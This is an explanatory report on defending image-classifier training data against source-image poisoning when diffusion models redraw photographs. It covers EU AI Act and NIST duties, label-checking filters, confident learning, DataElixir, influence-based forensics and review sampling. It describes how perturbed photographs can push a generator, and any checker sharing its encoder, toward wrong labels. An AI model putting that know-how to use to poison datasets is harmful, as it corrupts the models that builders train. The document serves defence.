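Data augmentation, which the guidance suggests as a remedy for poisoning, could backfire when the source images are poisoned. The rationale is that enough small variations of existing examples will outnumber the poisoned ones. The guidance specifies that the added data should be non-malicious, and the advice works if the builder knows which examples are clean. But a tool that redraws every source image also redraws the poisoned ones, and in source-image poisoning, redrawing creates the wrong labels.

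NIST gives provenance a more modest role. For attacks that aim to degrade a whole model, it suggests cleaning the dataset first, then protecting the cleaned version with provenance and integrity checks. That order makes sense because an integrity check on an uncleaned dataset would also protect any poisoned data in it. For attacks on a few chosen targets, which NIST calls "notoriously challenging" to defend against, it lists provenance alongside access controls and data cleaning. It also recommends provenance information for third-party models, which here would include the generator.

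### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act creates binding duties for some AI systems, but these do not apply yet. Articles 10 and 15 cover high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses listed in Annex III, such as some in employment and law enforcement, and certain products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or person who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A company selling a blood-cell classifier as a diagnostic device would probably have duties under these articles, while someone who maps weeds for a nature reserve probably would not.

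The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, lists practices that providers must manage, including how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they prepared it. Its examples of preparation are annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation. Redrawing photographs isn't listed, but "enrichment" plausibly covers it, and it is hard to document the origin of a generated picture without naming its source. A lineage record would be a natural way to comply, although the article doesn't prescribe one.

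Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires security measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. Source-image poisoning seems to be covered because it is an attempt to manipulate the training set, even though the attacker never alters the finished set directly. The words "where appropriate" leave the provider considerable room to decide which checks are worthwhile.

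The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both articles. According to the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't obvious whether retraining a classifier on new generated images would count as a significant design change.

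The amended Act, a European Union regulation, also applies to some suppliers. The provider of a high-risk AI system and any company that supplies it with models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. The rule could cover a company that sells an augmentation service. Tools that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models, so the developers of a free augmentation library would usually have no obligation to the provider under this rule.

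Two other provisions mention synthetic data or content, but neither deals with inherited labels. Article 4a lets providers use sensitive personal data to correct bias only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic data. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Such a mark could help a builder avoid mistaking a generated picture for a photograph when collecting data, but it wouldn't identify the source image or show whether the label still fits.

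## Auditing generated pictures and their labels

Besides checking the provenance of photographs, a builder can audit the generated pictures by running automatic checks on all of them and having people look at some. Researchers have tested the main automatic checks on failed edits, artificially changed labels and backdoor triggers. Nobody seems to have tested them on pictures generated from poisoned sources, so their value there must be partly inferred.

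### Comparing each picture with its label

The simplest check is to run a second classifier on every generated picture and compare its prediction with the inherited label. The builder can train this classifier on the real photographs alone or use a model such as CLIP to score each picture against the class names.

In *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of model in a tool called ALIA. It captions the training photographs, condenses the captions into fewer than ten settings (such as the edge of a lake), and redraws the photographs in those settings. Two filters then remove failed pictures.

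The first filter uses CLIP to compare each picture with "a photo of a bird" and five vaguer descriptions, such as "a photo of an object". ALIA keeps the picture only if the bird description matches best. This removes ruined pictures, but not pictures of the wrong bird species.

The second filter uses a classifier trained on the original photographs. For each class c, let t_c be the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label on training photographs of that class. If the classifier's top answer for a generated picture is ŷ, with probability p, ALIA discards the picture when

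p ≥ t_ŷ

If ŷ differs from the inherited label, ALIA discards the picture because the edit has probably changed the class. If ŷ matches the label, ALIA also discards the picture, because it probably adds little to the original. The filter therefore keeps only pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence.

If the threshold for cats is 0.95, ALIA discards a picture of a cat labelled "dog" when the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, but keeps the picture when the probability is 0.85. The threshold is probably high, since it comes from photographs that the classifier has already learned. A builder who worries mainly about wrong labels could lower the threshold for pictures where the classifier disagrees with the label, and keep those where it confidently agrees.

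Source-image poisoning should do little harm to this classifier, because the perturbed photographs it learns from have correct labels. The classifier may have only a few photographs per class to learn from, which is a bigger problem.

The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained with ALIA's pictures, averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs in brackets.

| Task | Without filters | With both filters |
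|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 82.6% (±2.2) | 84.9% (±1.9) |
| Bird species | 71.3% (±0.9) | 72.7% (±0.1) |
| Land birds and water birds | 70.2% (±0.5) | 71.4% (±1.9) |

Only the gain on bird species clearly exceeds the spread. The figures also don't show how many wrong labels the filters caught, and some of the gain may come from dropping near-copies. (These are corrected results. Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments after a user found a bug, and one of the traditional augmentation methods then beat ALIA on bird species.)

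According to *Sieve* (2024), which presents a method for cleaning captioned pictures, CLIP scores pass some bad pairs and reject some good ones because CLIP's own training data has noisy labels. A filter for picture quality can't replace the label check, since ordinary tools produce sharp pictures of the wrong class. Sastry and colleagues note that using many denoising steps requires an extra safeguard, such as a limit on the noise or a smaller training penalty for pictures made with more noise.

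### Comparing each picture with its source

The builder can learn more by running the same classifier on the source image. For a source labelled "dog", the two predictions might combine as follows.

| Answer for the source | Answer for the generated picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | The label is probably right |
| Dog | Cat | Label drift, or a perturbation that affects the generator |
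| Cat | Dog | A mislabelled source that the prompt corrected, or a classifier error |
| Cat | Cat | A mislabelled source, or a perturbation that also fools the classifier |

A builder would expect the result in the second row from source-image poisoning, but accidental drift gives the same result. The result in the last row could also come from a dataset link that now returns a different picture.

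A general similarity score is less useful because it may not reveal that an edit has corrupted the class, as with the tumour scan. Dunlap and colleagues distinguish such edits from those that wreck the picture, which get a very low score, and those that barely change it, which get a very high one.

The choice of model for measuring similarity also matters. Suppose a builder measures the distance between a source x and its generated version G(x) with the generator's own encoder:

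‖Enc(x) − Enc(G(x))‖

A poisoner can perturb a photograph of a dog so that its latent resembles that of a cat. If the generator then produces a cat, a person would see a dog and a cat, but a check that compares the two pictures' latents may pass the pair because it uses the same encoder that the perturbation targeted. An unrelated image model would be more likely to detect the difference, though perturbations sometimes transfer between models.

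Text encoders can cause a similar problem without an attacker. Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes prompts with a text encoder taken from CLIP. If that encoder confuses the names of two bird species, the generator may draw the wrong one, and a CLIP filter with the same encoder may accept the picture. A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of wrong labels would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same pictures.

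The generator's encoder could still help test the source images. The builder can encode a photograph and decode it without adding noise. An ordinary photograph should come back nearly unchanged. If a photograph of a dog comes back grey or with a cat's features, something has disturbed its latent. This test would miss perturbations that act mainly on the denoising network, and it is unclear how often harmless photographs would fail it.

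### Finding suspect labels with a trained classifier

After assembling the training set, the builder can look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. Confident learning, a widely used four-step method for this, comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019).

1. Split the dataset into parts, often four. Train a classifier on all but one part, predict the labels of the remaining part, and repeat until every picture has a prediction from a classifier that never trained on it.
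2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the pictures that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Look for pictures labelled "dog" whose probability of "cat" reaches the cat threshold, and do the same for every other pair of classes. If a picture reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong for each pair of classes, then remove the most suspicious pictures and train again.

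The separate thresholds compensate for a classifier that is generally more confident about some classes than others. ALIA's second filter uses a similar threshold but calculates it from pictures that the classifier trained on.

Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and tried several versions of the method. The versions found 78% to 96% of the wrong labels, and 64% to 82% of the labels they flagged were wrong. With 20% of the labels changed, training after removing the flagged images gave about 91% accuracy, compared with 78% or 79% for ordinary training on the noisy labels.

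A poisoned class would probably have far fewer errors than that. In one of the tests with 20% wrong labels, the method found 93% of them, and 65% of its flags were right, so it must have flagged about 12.5% of the correct labels. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 15% of the flags would be right in a class with 2.4% wrong labels. The true figure should be higher, since cleaner data makes a better classifier, but the builder should still expect many false alarms.

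Northcutt and colleagues had people check 500 flagged pictures with their original ImageNet labels. A real issue was found in 58%, but this includes pictures with several objects and pictures whose classes overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile". *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning finds on CIFAR-10 don't match well with those that people recognise.

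Source-image poisoning breaks the method's assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. If 14 mislabeled pictures all come from one source and show a cat on a blue sofa, pictures of cats on blue sofas are much more likely to be mislabeled than other cat pictures.

Splitting the data into parts at random can also hide the errors. With four parts, when the classifier predicts the label of one of the 14 cats, about ten of the others are in its training data. It may learn from those ten that cats on blue sofas are dogs, and then predict the same wrong label. The builder should therefore keep a source and all its generated versions in the same part.

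### DataElixir's label-transition test

In *DATAELIXIR*, Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) look for labels that change when a diffusion model redraws a picture. They first train a classifier on the suspect dataset so that it learns any backdoor in the data. Then they put each picture through five rounds of noising and denoising and save ten partly denoised versions from each round.

The classifier labels all 50 versions. If a trigger made it label a picture of a bird "airplane", the label should change to "bird" once redrawing removes the trigger. The method flags a picture if the second most common label appears at least five times, which it treats as a sign of such a change. It also flags pictures whose versions consistently get a label other than the stored one. It then looks for a class with unusually many flagged pictures, and replaces or relabels the flagged pictures in that class.

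On CIFAR-10, DataElixir found 97.9% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. After cleaning, the backdoors worked 1.5% of the time. The results on Tiny ImageNet were similar. InvLBA, whose trigger comes from a diffusion model, resisted DataElixir much better.

A generated picture of a cat labelled "dog" has no trigger to remove, so redrawing it should give another cat. If the classifier labels every redrawn version "cat", the method flags the picture, but comparing the classifier's prediction for the original picture with its label would have done the same. Redrawing might help if the classifier had memorised the wrong label for that exact picture. Even then, 12 wrong labels might not make their class stand out, in which case DataElixir would leave them in place.

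It is also slow. Each round used 150 denoising steps, so each picture needed 750 steps, while an augmentation tool set to 25 steps and a noise strength of 0.8 uses only 20 steps to generate a picture.

The method can also fail if its diffusion model was trained on poisoned data. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on data containing a patch trigger, the method still found 85% of the pictures with that patch, but the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time after cleaning. The same model worked well against four other attacks. A builder who fine-tunes a generator on suspect photographs should therefore not use it to check those photographs.

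### Tracing a mistake after training

For poison forensics, *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one mistake by the trained classifier and searches for the training pictures that caused it.

They use influence functions, which estimate how much each training picture contributed to a particular answer. Simply ranking the pictures by this score often misses the poison, so they measure how the score changes when they alter the misclassified picture. If I(z, x) is the influence of training picture z on the answer for picture x, and g is an alteration, the change is

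ΔI = I(z, g(x)) − I(z, x)

Each alteration assigns a random label and changes the picture, for example by blurring or rotating it. The influence of poisoned pictures falls sharply every time, while that of clean pictures shows no clear pattern. The method flags training pictures whose influence falls far enough under nearly all the alterations, and the builder retrains without them.

The tests covered three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the next best methods did so in three. But only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged pictures were poisoned. In the worst case, the method found about 78 of 125 poisoned pictures and also flagged roughly 3,600 clean ones. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, so it could lose that many without much harm. A project with only a few hundred pictures can't spare many clean ones, so its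 builder should use the flags to decide which pictures to inspect.

When the search started from a known poisoned training picture instead of a misclassified test picture, it succeeded on CIFAR-100 but failed on CIFAR-10, where one attack still worked every time. A builder who finds one mislabelled picture in the training set therefore can't rely on this method to find the others. On a set of larger photographs with a patch trigger, starting from five misclassified pictures instead of one raised the share of correct flags from 49% to 67%.

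The method seems well suited to finding cat pictures whose false "dog" labels make a classifier mistake similar cats for dogs, but none of the tests covered this case. If the builder has lineage records, grouping the flags by source could make them more informative. Twenty flags on pictures from one source would deserve more attention than twenty on unrelated pictures.

### How many pictures people need to check

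Suppose a builder distrusts the automatic checks and has someone inspect a random sample. If a share q of the pictures have wrong labels, the probability that n random pictures include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

which is roughly 3/q when q is small.

In the earlier example of a class with 500 pictures, 12 had wrong labels because of perturbed sources. That is 2.4% of the class, so the builder needs 124 pictures. If the dataset has 100 classes of this size, the same 12 errors make up 0.024% of it, and a random sample of the whole dataset needs about 12,500 pictures. At ten seconds per picture, the first sample takes about 21 minutes and the second about 35 hours. (The formula assumes that the builder might draw the same picture twice. Without repeats, the samples shrink to about 110 and 11,000.)

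Auditing by class requires checking far fewer pictures than random sampling only if the builder knows which class to audit. Checking 124 pictures in each of the 100 classes would take 12,400 checks, almost as many as the random sample. The builder can reduce that number by starting with the riskiest classes, such as those with many photographs from strangers or many generated pictures per source. Separate samples also help when classes differ in size, since a random sample of the whole dataset may contain very few pictures of a rare class.

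Leaving out the original photographs reduces the sample a little further, from 124 pictures to 99, because all the inherited-label errors are among the generated pictures. Twelve errors among 400 generated pictures is an error rate of 3%.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every wrong label. If the inspector misses one in ten, the sample of 124 has to grow to 138. If all 124 pictures are labelled correctly, the builder can say with 95% confidence that the share of wrong labels in the class is below about 2.4%, but not that the class is clean.

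Finding an error also doesn't reveal its cause. If 2% of the pictures from untouched sources drift by accident, the class contains seven or eight accidental errors besides the 12 from the attack. The inspector would probably find an accidental error even without an attack.

### Grouping pictures by source

Attacks and accidents should differ more clearly in how their errors cluster. Suppose the tool makes four pictures from each source, accidental drift affects 2% of the pictures from clean sources, and 60% of the pictures from perturbed sources change class. If each picture changes independently, the probability that at least three of the four are wrong is

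4r³(1 − r) + r⁴

where r is the error rate for that kind of source. This gives about 0.003% for clean sources and 48% for perturbed ones. The table compares this rule with looser ones. The last column uses a lower success rate of 26.6%, taken from the GeNIe results at a noise strength of 0.5.

| Wrong pictures needed to flag a source | Clean sources flagged | Perturbed sources flagged, 60% success | Perturbed sources flagged, 26.6% success |
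|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 4 | 7.8% | 97% | 71% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 0.23% | 82% | 29% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.003% | 48% | 6% |

The example class has 95 clean sources and 5 perturbed ones. Flagging sources with at least two wrong pictures would catch about four of the perturbed sources and usually no clean ones. Raising the threshold to three would catch only two or three perturbed sources, but it would suit a large dataset better, where the 0.23% of clean sources flagged at a threshold of two would make a long list.

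Somebody has to judge all the pictures before the builder can count the errors. A person could judge one class of 400 generated pictures in a little over an hour. An automatic checker that misses 10% of wrong labels and rejects 5% of correct ones would still work fairly well. With the three-picture rule, it would flag about 0.1% of the clean sources and 41% of the perturbed ones.

All these figures depend on pictures drifting independently, which is doubtful because pictures from the same source probably drift together. For example, nearly every version of a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a cat may drift.

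In the extreme case, a source either keeps its class in all four pictures or loses it in all four. The average rates stay the same, but 2% of the clean sources fail the three-picture test instead of 0.003%. The list for the class then contains about two clean sources and three perturbed ones. If only this class was attacked, the list for the whole dataset of 10,000 sources contains about 200 clean sources and the same three perturbed ones. Real drift presumably falls between the two extremes.

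A cluster of errors is a good reason to inspect a source, but it isn't proof of an attack. The builder could gather more evidence by recompressing the photograph and generating pictures from both versions several times with the same settings. If the recompressed version gives dogs and the original gives cats, a perturbation is more likely than ordinary drift. If both give cats, the result is less informative, because some perturbations survive compression. This comparison would need testing before anyone relied on it.

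### False alarms and human review

Throwing out every picture that fails a check can remove the variety the builder wanted from augmentation. A classifier trained on ordinary dogs will most often reject pictures of dogs with an unusual coat or pose, even when the labels are right.

Suppose a class of dogs has 400 correctly labelled generated pictures, 40 of which show a rare coat colour. If the filter rejects 2% of the ordinary pictures and 30% of the rare ones, it removes about 7 ordinary pictures and 12 rare ones. The overall false-alarm rate, under 5%, can seem acceptable despite the heavy loss of rare pictures, so the builder should check which pictures the filter removes as well as how many.

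Rejected pictures can go to a person instead. With the automatic checker described above, the class with 12 errors would give about 30 rejected pictures, 11 of them with wrong labels, and a person could sort them in five minutes. Across all 100 classes, the person would have to check about 2,000 rejected pictures to find the same 11, apart from any errors caused by accidental drift. That would take five or six hours, which is tedious but feasible for a project of this size.

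Reviewers should see the generated picture and the list of classes, but not the inherited label, which could sway them in doubtful cases. They also need a way to mark a picture as unclear, like the middle option that Dünkel and colleagues gave their annotators. Almost anybody can review pictures of dogs and cats, but pictures of leafy spurge or blood cells need a specialist, whose time may cost more than generating them did.

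It also makes sense to have people check trial pictures before generating the whole dataset. Dunlap and colleagues chose their settings by looking at 40 trial pictures, made from ten photographs, for each combination of settings. Their usual tool damaged or removed the birds in one dataset, so they switched to InstructPix2Pix for it. On the camera-trap photographs, InstructPix2Pix worked less well than the usual tool because it often erased most of the original picture. A small trial like this could reveal a high rate of accidental drift, but would probably miss a few perturbed sources among hundreds.

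Dropping a suspicious source and its versions may take less work than investigating it. This removes 1% of the pictures in a class with 100 sources but 5% in a class with 20, where the photograph may also be the only one of its kind. Human review is therefore most worthwhile for small classes.
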